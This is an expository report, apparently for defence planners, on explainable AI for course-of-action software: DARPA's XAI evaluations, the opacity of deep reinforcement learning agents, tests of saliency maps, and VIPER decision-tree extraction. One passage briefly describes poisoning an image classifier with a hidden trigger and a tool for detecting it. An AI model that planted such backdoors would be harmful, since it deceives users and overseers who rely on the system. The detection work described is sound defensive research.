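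The evaluators planned four conditions. Some users would work with the explainable system and its explanations, some with the same system but no explanations, some with partial explanations, and some with an ordinary opaque system of the best current type. The last group was needed to check whether the explainable system led to better decisions than an opaque one, which comparing the first two groups could not show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make the right decision in 70 of 100 cases without explanations and in 78 with them. If users of the opaque system are right in 82 cases, they still do better than users of the explainable system, perhaps because its developers gave up accuracy to make it explainable.

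In the program's second phase, DARPA also planned to test all the teams on common problems set by the evaluator, but it dropped the plan because it came to see more value in trying many approaches across many subjects. The decision broadened the program but removed the best chance to find out which methods of explanation work better, since a result from bird photographs can't be ranked against one from a strategy game. Instead, the evaluators built a system for scoring the design of user studies, which covered the task, the users, the hypothesis and the analysis. A sound study could score high even if the explanation it tested was poor.

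DARPA also asked the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be, and then to check the predictions against the other teams' results. This proved out of reach, so the team produced descriptive models instead, which trace how an explanation leads to a better mental model, and then to better performance and appropriate trust. These models help researchers decide what to measure, but researchers still have to run an experiment to find out whether a given explanation will help a given officer.

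### What 12,700 participants showed

By the program's end, about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85 percent, worked alone, many of them through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Samples this large help detect general effects, but they don't make up for the differences between online workers and brigade commanders.

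Matt Turek, who took over as program manager in 2019, lists the main lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reports that users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only state them. This preference would hold even if the explanations were false. He also reports that explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for people to need the help, and that they help more when the AI is wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

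Interpreting an explanation also takes effort, which can make people perform worse. A commander with ten minutes to decide may do better with one sentence than with a full account of the network's behavior. Turek adds that measurements can change over time, so a single session may not predict how an officer will treat the software after a month of use. His summary gives no effect sizes for these lessons, and the only evaluation report it cites is from May 2019, after the first phase. The lessons are best read as a summary of the program's general experience.

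The Berkeley team also built a self-driving system that accepts written rules as advice from its user, and found that this raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. The advice also made the driving safer because it supplied knowledge the system had not learned. A commander who raises the weight of losses in a decision matrix is giving this kind of advice. In planning software, letting commanders correct a plan may prove as valuable as letting them question it, although higher trust is desirable only if the corrected system is trustworthy.

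The program also produced evidence against its own assumption about performance. Berkeley's Guided Zoom technique compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier used during training, and can change the answer where the two don't match. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs, and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. DARPA's managers also suggested that training a system to produce explanations can improve performance more generally by giving it extra guidance about what to learn, though they cautioned that this may not hold in every case.

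These gains show that the trade-off does not always hold, but they are small and come from labeling photographs. In Guided Zoom, the software itself uses the explanations. Its accuracy would be the same if no person read them, so the accuracy figures do not measure whether explanations improve human decisions.

Users can learn to predict a system's answers without learning to tell whether they are correct, so it matters which ability researchers measure. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explains a diagnosis of collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, by showing the radiologist similar images from its training. In a user study, radiologists were better at predicting what the algorithm would say than at predicting whether the patient had the condition, so the examples had evidently taught them something about the software. An officer might likewise learn that the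 planner always chooses the forest trail without learning whether the trail is the better route.

Explanations also helped people find deliberate sabotage. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier so that it works normally until a hidden trigger appears in the picture. A team at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding such triggers, and as of September 2020 a person using it did better than the available automated detectors. As with Full Spectrum Command, one of the most useful things about the explanations was that they exposed faults before anyone had to rely on the system.

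### The missing test with commanders

Turek's diagram of the people who need explanations includes a commander, but the program never gave commanders an operational plan and measured whether an explanation improved their decision to accept or reject it. The strategy games came closest, but even the autonomy problem, as DARPA defined it, differs from a commander's decision. The drone operator sees what the machine did before deciding what to let it do next, while a commander has to decide before the battle whether to commit a battalion to a particular plan, with no earlier run of that plan to review.

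The correct answer is also harder to establish. Researchers can verify whether a photograph shows a woodpecker and count how often an explanation led people to the right label, but nobody knows the correct plan for taking a defended bridge. Turek himself asks how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, including those in which every available course of action is risky and will have bad consequences.

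He proposes to compare the decision-maker under test with a group of trusted ones. Everyone responds to the same scenarios, and researchers turn the responses into a profile of each decision-maker. They then calculate how closely the software's profile matches the spread of profiles in the reference group. An illustration on his slides gives a close match an alignment score of 0.83 and a poor one 0.1. Using a whole group is sensible because experienced people disagree, as radiologists do when they outline the same tumor.

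This would be a reasonable way to test whether software weighs casualties against speed roughly as experienced officers do. But it would give a low score to a plan better than any those officers would have proposed, because the plan would be unusual.

### Later work on explaining plans

Later defense research has dealt more directly with plans. *Enabling Understanding of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent Wargaming Decisions* describes prototype displays for an agent that learned to fight simulated naval battles through deep reinforcement learning. The Institute for Systems Engineering Research completed the underlying war game in the 2021 fiscal year. The displays are for mission planners and the people who train the agent. They include charts of training results, heat maps of the agent's paths, pictures of the network's weights, and graphs of ablation tests, in which researchers remove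 part of a system and measure what changes.

The displays probably don't serve engineers and planners equally well. A training chart can show an engineer that learning has stalled, but a planner could easily mistake a high reward for a good plan, as with Corbett's simulated squad. A heat map shows where the agent usually goes. If the agent always keeps ships close to the coast, the planner can see the habit and ask an expert whether it makes sense, but the map doesn't show what the agent gains from it. Drawing the network's weights in color doesn't explain what they mean. Ablation graphs are closest to Debrief's method. If the agent plays just as well without information about enemy submarines, the planner learns that it wasn't making much use of that information and has good reason to worry about a plan for waters full of submarines.

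Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024) at Charles River Analytics have returned to symbolic methods. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* starts from the success of deep reinforcement learning in strategy games, where it found innovative strategies by exploring a very large number of options. The researchers apply neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, to military courses of action. If such a planner stores "the enemy holds the ridge" as a named fact, a user could delete the fact and run the plan again, much as Johnson did with his simulated pilot. How much that would explain depends on which part of the planner makes the choice. If the symbols only describe the options and a network still scores them, the user will learn that the ridge changed the score, but not why it changed by that amount.

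## Why was deep reinforcement learning so hard to justify?

A commander who wants reasons from a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) faces four obstacles. The network outputs a number, its internal features don't match the concepts planners use, an action may pay off only many steps later, and the agent may have learned no general rule that could serve as a reason. Researchers have recently made progress on the mismatched features and the delayed payoffs, mostly in puzzles and chess. Agents that lack a general rule are still common.

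### What a score of 0.62 tells a planner

Suppose the software gives the northern route to the bridge a value of 0.62 and the southern route 0.58. The planner can see that the software rates the northern route slightly higher, but the meaning of 0.62 depends on the reward. If the designers gave one point for seizing the bridge, nothing for failing and no discount for delay, the network is predicting success in 62 of 100 simulated battles. But with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a certain success nine steps away is worth 0.63, so almost the same score could describe a risky plan or a slow, safe one. If the reward also subtracts points for casualties, 0.62 is not a probability.

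The score also has no margin of error. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose adding two figures. One is the value estimate error, the gap between the reward the network predicted and the reward the agent collected. The other is the distance between the current situation and the most similar one in training, as the network represents them. If the typical error is 0.10, a lead of 0.04 for the northern route means little. However, calculating the error requires playing the episode to its end, which a commander can do only in a simulator.

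The researchers combined these figures with written comments and "what if" results in a display, and tested it on 18 people who watched agents play an Atari game. Average acceptance of the system was 4.02 out of 5 with the display and 2.67 without it. Average trust was 3.32 with the display and 2.6 without it. The paper's abstract describes the increase in trust as statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants with the display were only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform, so they accepted the software more readily without understanding it much better.

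Designers can do more about the single score. Saulières covers reward decomposition, in which the software keeps a separate value estimate for each part of the reward. In an invented example, the northern route might score 0.80 for the bridge minus 0.18 for losses, and the southern route 0.70 minus 0.12. A commander who counts losses twice as heavily would get 0.44 for the north and 0.46 for the south, and would choose the south. This is only a rough correction, because the agent would still fight both battles according to the original weights. The separate estimates give her grounds to challenge the recommendation, but they don't explain why the network expects heavier losses in the north.

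### Features that planners have no words for

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, look back on Charles River Analytics' work in DARPA's explainable AI program. They use apartment rents to show how a network hides its reasoning. In their readable model, the rent is 2.1 times the area plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms plus 500, so anyone can see that larger apartments cost more. They then put two intermediate quantities between the apartment and the rent:

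z₁ = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232

z₂ = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500

rent = 0.2 × z₁ − 0.4 × z₂ − 125

Multiplying out the three formulas gives 28.6 − 0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms, which makes larger apartments cheaper. Few readers would notice this from the three formulas, and the researchers don't mention it. A deep network may have millions of intermediate quantities with nonlinear steps between them, so nobody can multiply it out this way.

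Experiments on a network's inputs can also mislead people. Druce and his coauthors give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that it would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothes, but experiments on pixels can lead to false conclusions about clothes. Their solution was to learn a separate causal model whose inputs were conditions a user could name.

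Chess programs offer some evidence on how far a network's features differ from an expert's. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the activity of its trained network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of another strong chess network. They trained probes, small classifiers that try to detect a concept from a network's activity, on ideas such as control of the center. The best probes were right up to 85 percent of the time in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of a move.

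That network learned to predict good moves without reinforcement learning, so the result applies only indirectly to deep RL. A simple probe can also miss a concept that the network stores in a complicated form. But the two studies are compatible, because a network can represent center control without using it to choose a move. Similarly, an engineer who found a feature resembling "cover" inside a planning network would not yet know whether that feature led the network to choose the forest trail. To find out, the engineer would have to change the feature and see whether the choice changed.

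### Payoffs that arrive many moves later

Officers usually justify a move by what it leads to. For example, one company fires on the ridge now so that two others can use the road in an hour. The most common deep RL agents are "model-free," meaning they have no explicit model of how the world will respond to their actions. Such an agent learns which actions tend to lead to good outcomes, but its value estimate reduces everything that happens in between to one number. If the commander asks what would happen after a move, there is no obvious place in the network to look for the answer.

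Delayed benefits also make good moves look bad. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) notes that a decisive action may not show its benefit until long afterward, and that the results may look unfavorable in the meantime. Its example is the video game *Dota 2*, in which an agent may play up to 80,000 turns in a match. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would press the attack, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Although this relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

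A staff can keep running the agent in the simulator to see what happens next. This shows one likely course of events, but not which of those events the agent's choice depended on.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read an agent's plans directly. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. The researchers guessed that an agent that planned would keep track, for each square, of whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. They trained simple probes to look for this information and found it. The probes' output, laid over the board, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the researchers could watch the agent replace a short, blocked route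 with a longer one.

The researchers then altered these internal plans, and the agent carried out the altered versions. This is strong evidence that the plans helped cause the moves, the kind of evidence that was missing for center control in chess. For this agent, "I'm pushing the box left so that I can bring it down to the target later" would be a faithful explanation.

But Sokoban is a favorable case. The researchers knew which concepts to look for because the puzzle is a grid of squares, and the network's internal layout has the same shape. The agent sees the whole board, every push has a predictable result, and there is no opponent. A plan for the bridge depends mainly on what the defenders will do, and nobody has a list of the concepts a network might use to represent their actions.

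### The agent that had memorized its moves

The team at Charles River Analytics met the most basic obstacle early in DARPA's program. Druce and colleagues recall spending a week playing 1980s video games to find one suited to explanation. They chose *Amidar*, in which the player moves along the lines of a grid, scores points for covering each line segment for the first time, and must avoid five enemies. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network form of Q-learning, to play it. The agent learned to finish all or most of the first level. It would approach an enemy and turn onto a side path at the last moment, much as a skilled player might.

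The researchers wanted to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have continued straight ahead." To do so, they changed the situation and checked whether the agent's action changed in a sensible way, but they found no consistent pattern. After a long search for errors in their explanation software, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

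The researchers ran the game with fewer enemies and then with none. They also painted some segments in advance, as if the player had already covered them, and moved the player to other parts of the board. The agent's score collapsed in every case. The researchers concluded that the agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had learned no rule for choosing moves in others. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and who has no idea what he would have done in a different situation because the script doesn't cover it.

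Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report the underlying experiments in more detail. In one example, they filled in a single line segment before the game began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth. In the worst conditions, it mostly stood still. The network also consistently overestimated the value of situations it could not have met in training, whereas its errors in the normal game were small and about equally often too high or too low. A planner who relied on these estimates would therefore get the most inflated ones in unfamiliar situations.

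Witty and his coauthors also trained new agents on the altered boards to check whether those boards were simply harder. Agents trained with prefilled segments earned 77 percent of the original agent's normal reward, and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90 percent. Those boards were clearly playable, so the original agent's failure on them is good evidence of memorization. Agents trained with enemies removed earned only 14 percent, so the original agent's collapse on boards with fewer enemies, though the most striking result, is weaker evidence of memorization.

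Something in the network caused every move, so Druce, Harradon and Tittle go a little too far when they call the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable." They inferred that the agent was using the enemies as a signal for how to act. "It turned west because the enemies were in a pattern where turning west had worked before" might be a faithful explanation, and it would be useful to a commander as a warning against using the software on new ground. But it gives no reason to expect the move to work anywhere else, and a staff needs such a reason to defend a plan for a battle that hasn't happened yet.

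### Would a different algorithm have learned a rule?

Druce and colleagues next tested whether the algorithm was at fault. They compared DQN with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. They trained both algorithms on up to 10,000 levels of CoinRun, a game designed to supply many different levels. PPO then succeeded on 90 percent of new levels and DQN on 80 percent. They also compared the two in CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The starting positions varied far more in the test than in training. PPO kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92 percent of tests and DQN in 82 percent.

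The researchers also tried MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead. In CartPole, a very simple task, it did best of the three at keeping the pole up for 50 steps or fewer, but came second over 500 steps. The researchers had limited its predictions to 50 steps because longer ones took too much computing time. An agent that looks ahead would probably be easier to explain, since it has predictions to show, but MuZero needed too much computing time for them to get it to run on the more complex games.

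All three algorithms did poorly in environments that differed from their training, so changing the algorithm reduced the problem but did not remove it. More varied training helped more. In the *Amidar* experiments, Witty and colleagues had one agent take 50 random actions at the start of each training game, which nearly doubled its reward on the altered boards. An agent that succeeds in thousands of different settings must rely on something those settings have in common, so its choices are more likely to have a general reason that can be reported. That reason could still be bad if all the settings share a flaw, such as defenders who never reinforce the bridge.

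These experiments date from 2021 or earlier, but the problem persists. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Atari games modified to be easier or only slightly different. In *Pong*, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's position from the paddle's. When the researchers made the paddle stand still while the ball approached the agent, the agents played worse, although the change should not affect a player who is watching the ball. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent, had not revealed this shortcut because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

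About 130 people also played the games, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games and fell on two. The scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep RL agents, fell by more than half on 10 of the 15, although its average over a wider set of altered games stayed above human expert level. Agents that used decision trees and named objects, such as "ball" and "paddle," did better, losing less than 30 percent of their scores on nine games. They still failed on many changes to the rules. A policy that people can read may therefore also depend on a shortcut, though a reader has some chance of finding it.

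The study's title is broader than its experiments support. Most of the algorithms were several years old, and the agents had trained on a single version of each game, the condition most likely to produce shortcuts. The results show that standard training still produces agents like the one in *Amidar*, but they leave open whether training on many versions of a game would prevent this.

### Explaining a strategy the expert doesn't know

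An agent may also have a sound general strategy that is hard to explain because it is better than anything the expert knows. Andrulis and colleagues argue this in a position paper, without experiments. They expect deep RL to find superhuman strategies in practical fields, as it did in Go with AlphaGo's move 37. People usually can't test such a strategy often enough in real operations to build a representative record, so they argue that experts will have to understand it before they can trust it.

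Some researchers object to judging explanations by whether people can predict what the model will do. That standard assumes the expert already understands the problem and can easily recognize the right action, which isn't true when the strategy is beyond the expert's ability. They want explanations at the "domain level," in terms an expert can use without knowing anything about machine learning. Such an explanation would cover what is likely to happen next, what would happen under different conditions, what the risks are, and how well the model fits the current situation. Much of this would be familiar to an officer from war games.

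Andrulis and his coauthors also think, with good reason, that a simplified copy of the network is unlikely to preserve a superhuman strategy in any meaningful way. A copy that agrees with the original on 95 of 100 decisions may differ on the five that no human would have thought of. Newer methods can copy more complex agents. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) produce readable copies of agents that take images as input and choose among many actions. They say earlier work of this type was typically limited to small inputs and two actions. But they train the copy on situations that the original agent visits, so it has no examples of how the agent behaves elsewhere.

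However, a strategy can be hard to discover and still be easy to learn. Andrulis and colleagues themselves quote a leading *Dota 2* player who lost to a deep RL system and said that players had since largely copied its style. Schut and colleagues tested this possibility more carefully with AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished its preferred sequences of moves from inferior ones. They kept those that were missing from human games and helped another AI program improve at similar positions. Then they showed four top grandmasters example positions with AlphaZero's moves.

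After the lesson, the grandmasters seemed better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. According to Schut and colleagues, the grandmasters' comments indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. Four people are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the gain may have come from practice. The researchers had also selected concepts that another program could learn, which probably excluded the hardest ones. Still, the results suggest that experts can learn at least part of a superhuman strategy.

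The grandmasters, however, learned the concepts from examples rather than verbal explanations. Schut and colleagues say these concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Their best description of the idea behind the queen's withdrawal is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board," which would not help anyone find the move. This supports Andrulis and colleagues' doubts about simplified accounts, but it also suggests that a staff might learn more from studying many of a planner's solutions in peacetime than from reading a paragraph about the current plan. However, the grandmasters were studying moves known to be strong, while officers would be studying solutions that had worked only in a simulator.

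The same limitation weakens explanation, the remedy that Andrulis and colleagues propose because real operations allow too few tests. Projections and "what if" results also have to come from a simulator or the model itself. If the simulated defenders never reinforce the bridge, the projections will show them staying put, in language any officer can follow. The *Amidar* agent had also seemed easy to describe in a player's terms, since it appeared to hide from enemies and wait for them to pass. The researchers had to change the board to discover that it had learned no such tactics.

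## Can saliency maps and simplified copies show why an agent acted?

Observers misjudged the *Amidar* agent because they could see only its moves. Saliency maps would also show them which parts of the input were influential, and surrogates would give them a readable copy of the network. Researchers have tested both, mostly on video games. Both can reveal faults in an agent, but people easily infer reasons from them that had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

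### How a saliency map works

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the network's output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and it highlights the pixels with the largest effect. This is quick, but brightening a pixel may not resemble anything that could happen in the game, and the maps are often hard to interpret.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used larger changes, called perturbations. Their software blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. The saliency of the patch is

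S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original screen, I′ is the screen with the blurred patch, and π gives the network's raw score for each available action. The software squares the change in each score, adds the squares and halves the sum. Suppose that blurring the ball changes the score for "up" from 2.0 to 1.4 and the score for "down" from 1.0 to 1.2. The saliency of the ball is half of 0.36 + 0.04, or 0.20. The software repeats this across the screen in steps of five pixels, and makes a second map in the same way for the value estimate. An engineer could apply the method to the bridge planner by blurring the ridge and measuring how much the scores for the road and the trail change.

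The maps changed the researchers' minds about an agent that played *Pong*. It beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. The researchers watched it play and thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But while the agent was lining up the shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that it was carrying out a precise series of actions that worked because this opponent was completely predictable.

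The researchers also tested the method on agents with a known fault. They trained some agents to imitate a strong player while a few pixels at the top of the screen gave away that player's next move. Other agents got random pixels in the same place. Nobody could tell the two groups apart from their play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The researchers then asked 31 students which of two *Breakout* agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 48 percent chose the agent that relied on the hints and 35 percent chose the other. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 26 percent chose the agent that relied on the hints and 58 percent chose the other. Every student saw the ordinary videos first, so some of the change may have come from a second viewing. The fault was also very easy to spot on the maps, because the hints sat in a fixed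 place that should have been irrelevant to play.

Chess exposes a weakness in this formula. If the software removes White's queen, all of White's moves become worse, so the map highlights the queen even when she has nothing to do with the move. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to correct this. It converts the values of all legal moves into shares that add up to 1, removes one piece at a time, and calculates two numbers. Δp is the drop in the chosen move's share. K measures how little the other moves change relative to each other, from 1 for no change down toward 0. The saliency of the piece is

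S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

which is low if either number is low. In an invented example, removing a knight that protects the attacking piece gives Δp = 0.40 and K = 0.80, so its saliency is 0.53. Removing the queen hurts all moves about equally, so Δp is only 0.02 and her saliency is 0.04. Removing a certain pawn mainly improves one alternative move, which gives Δp = 0.40 but K = 0.10, and a saliency of 0.16.

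Forty chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of good club players, solved puzzles with and without saliency maps. They solved 57 percent without a map and 72 percent with SARFA. With maps from the method of Greydanus and his coauthors they solved 41 percent, and with maps from another earlier method only 25 percent. The paper's text describes this last method as slightly better than no map, but its own table contradicts that. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program, so a good map was in effect a hint. The study shows that maps can help or seriously hurt performance depending on the quality of the hint, which should worry anyone who wants to show heat maps to a staff. It doesn't show that SARFA's maps match what caused Stockfish's choices.

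### Changing the game to check the explanation

A saliency map shows where a change in the picture would affect the agent. To turn that into a reason, a person has to guess what the highlighted object means to the agent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a study funded by the US Air Force, examined how often researchers check such guesses. In 90 papers, it found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

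They then tested three explanations themselves, using versions of Atari games in which they could move the objects. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it weakened when the researchers moved them left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the highlight.

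In *Amidar*, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost all the time. The agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorized route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The resets and random numbers hurt the agent's play, but the score stayed about as salient as before in every case. The correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Someone watching the maps could not have told which changes had hurt the agent's play.

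Nearby enemies seemed to have higher saliency, so the third explanation was that the agent avoided enemies by detecting the ones close to it. Over 1,000 frames of play, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak, and it was positive for some of the five enemies and negative for others. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation was close to zero for all five.

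These results count against the explanations people drew from the saliency maps more than against the maps themselves. An agent that responds to a tunnel on one side of the screen and ignores it on the other may have no general concept of a tunnel, and in that case the map was accurate. An officer could make the same mistake by seeing a highlighted ridge and concluding that the planning software had learned the value of high ground. To check that, the staff would have to move the ridge, or take the defenders off it, and run the planner again. They could do this without a saliency map, but the map might give them the idea of testing the ridge. Atrey and her coauthors recommend saliency maps for this kind of exploration.

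### Does the map depend on the network?

A map can also look sensible while depending very little on the network. A program that only traces edges will outline the bird in a photograph, and a viewer may conclude from the outline that the classifier relied on the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to image classifiers. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

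Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative influences and produces cleaner pictures, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. With two other methods, the map's values changed a great deal but a person could still make out the bird, so looking at a map is a poor way to judge it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the first test was unfair to guided backpropagation. If a photograph contains one object in the center, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps for trained and untrained networks don't prove that the method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld made images that each combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group.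 Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the relevant one for the trained network. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the images used. They also warn that a carefully run test of this kind may be too easy to pass, so passing it is weak evidence that a map is right.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied these tests to deep reinforcement learning. They compared five methods on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 situations from each game. When they randomized the agents' weights, most of the methods produced clearly different maps. The blurring method of Greydanus and his coauthors was an exception. Its maps depended little on the last layer, even though that layer has the greatest effect on the agent's choice. Huber and his coauthors attribute this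 to the method's formula, which adds up the changes in all the actions' scores. When they measured only the change in the chosen action's score, the problem largely disappeared.

They also tested whether the highlighted pixels influenced the agent. They started with a screen fully obscured by either black or random noise, then uncovered about 1.2 percent of it at a time, most salient pixels first. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, or at least faster than with a random map. They measured both the value estimate and the chosen action's advantage over the alternatives.

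None of the methods did well throughout, even though the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings to give them a fair chance. Occlusion sensitivity, one of the methods, makes its maps by covering patches of the screen with a single color. On *Pac-Man*, with black patches, it scored 3.08 for the value estimate when the test screen was black, while random maps scored 0.53. When the test screen was noise, it scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. With gray patches, it scored 2.98 on noise but only about as well as random maps on black. The agent was the same each time, so whether the maps seemed accurate depended on the patch color the researchers chose.

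In the benchmark, SARFA was best at finding what favored the chosen action, while occlusion sensitivity was best at finding what raised the value of the situation as a whole. A planning display could easily confuse the two. SARFA never highlighted the game's score in the maps the researchers examined, although the other methods regularly did. The score is a good sign of how the game is going but need not affect the next move. A commander may need different maps to answer "Why do you expect to take the bridge?" and "Why the trail instead of the road?"

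### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, such as "Does the enemy hold the ridge?" and "Are there more than five hours of daylight left?", that ends in an action. A widely used method for copying a network into a tree is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works in rounds:

1. The network plays, and the software records each situation and the action the network chose.
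2. The software fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays. It makes mistakes and ends up in situations that the network would have avoided, and the software records what the network would do there.
4. The software adds the new records to the old ones, fits another tree, and returns to step 3.

At the end it keeps the tree that performs best. Without step 3, the tree would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

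VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where V(s) is the value of the situation if the network keeps control and min Q(s,a) is the value of the worst available action. Suppose a battalion can leave at 5:00 or 5:10, and the network values these choices at 10 and 9.8. The weight is 0.2. Later it reaches a fork where one track is safe, with a value of 10, and the other is mined, with a value of −40. The weight there is 50, so a record of the fork is 250 times as likely to enter the training sample.

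The weighting made the trees much smaller. For *Pong*, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (branching points and endpoints) that won by the maximum score, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967. The trees used a short list of positions and speeds that software had extracted from the screen, so the researchers had translated the pixels into terms people use. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network, 4,014 against 4,189.

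A tree of that size is readable only in principle. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that software can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER doesn't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting at once, which is closer to the problem of directing platoons.

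Bastani and his coauthors wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In a simplified version of *Pong*, a network and the 31-node tree that copied it both played perfectly in tests. The proof software then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not fail there, so anyone who had studied the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had the same fault. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one rule at the top, then proved that it would never lose.

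The repaired tree could replace the network. Its rules would then determine its choices, so it would no longer matter whether the tree matches the network. The drawbacks are any performance lost in copying and the work of describing the battlefield in terms a tree can use.

### What 95 percent agreement means

If the network stays in charge, the usual measure of the copy is its agreement rate, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network. A rate of 95 percent sounds high, but a plan contains many decisions. If a battle takes 20 of them and the disagreements are independent, the chance that the copy matches the network every time is

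0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To match all 20 decisions in 95 percent of battles, the copy would have to agree on about 99.7 percent of individual decisions.

Real disagreements between the copy and the agent are seldom independent, and the agreement rate doesn't show how they are spread across battles. The copy could match the whole plan in 95 percent of battles if all the disagreements fall in the other 5 percent, or in no battles if each contains exactly one disagreement.

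A copy can also have a high agreement rate and still get the important decisions wrong. If 990 of 1,000 recorded decisions are routine marches and ten are responses to a counterattack, a tree that matches the network on every march and on none of the counterattacks has an agreement rate of 99 percent. A small tree is likely to end up this way because it has only a few tests, and using them on common situations raises agreement the most. VIPER's weights reduce this problem, but they come from the network's own value estimates, and the *Amidar* agent's estimates were least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

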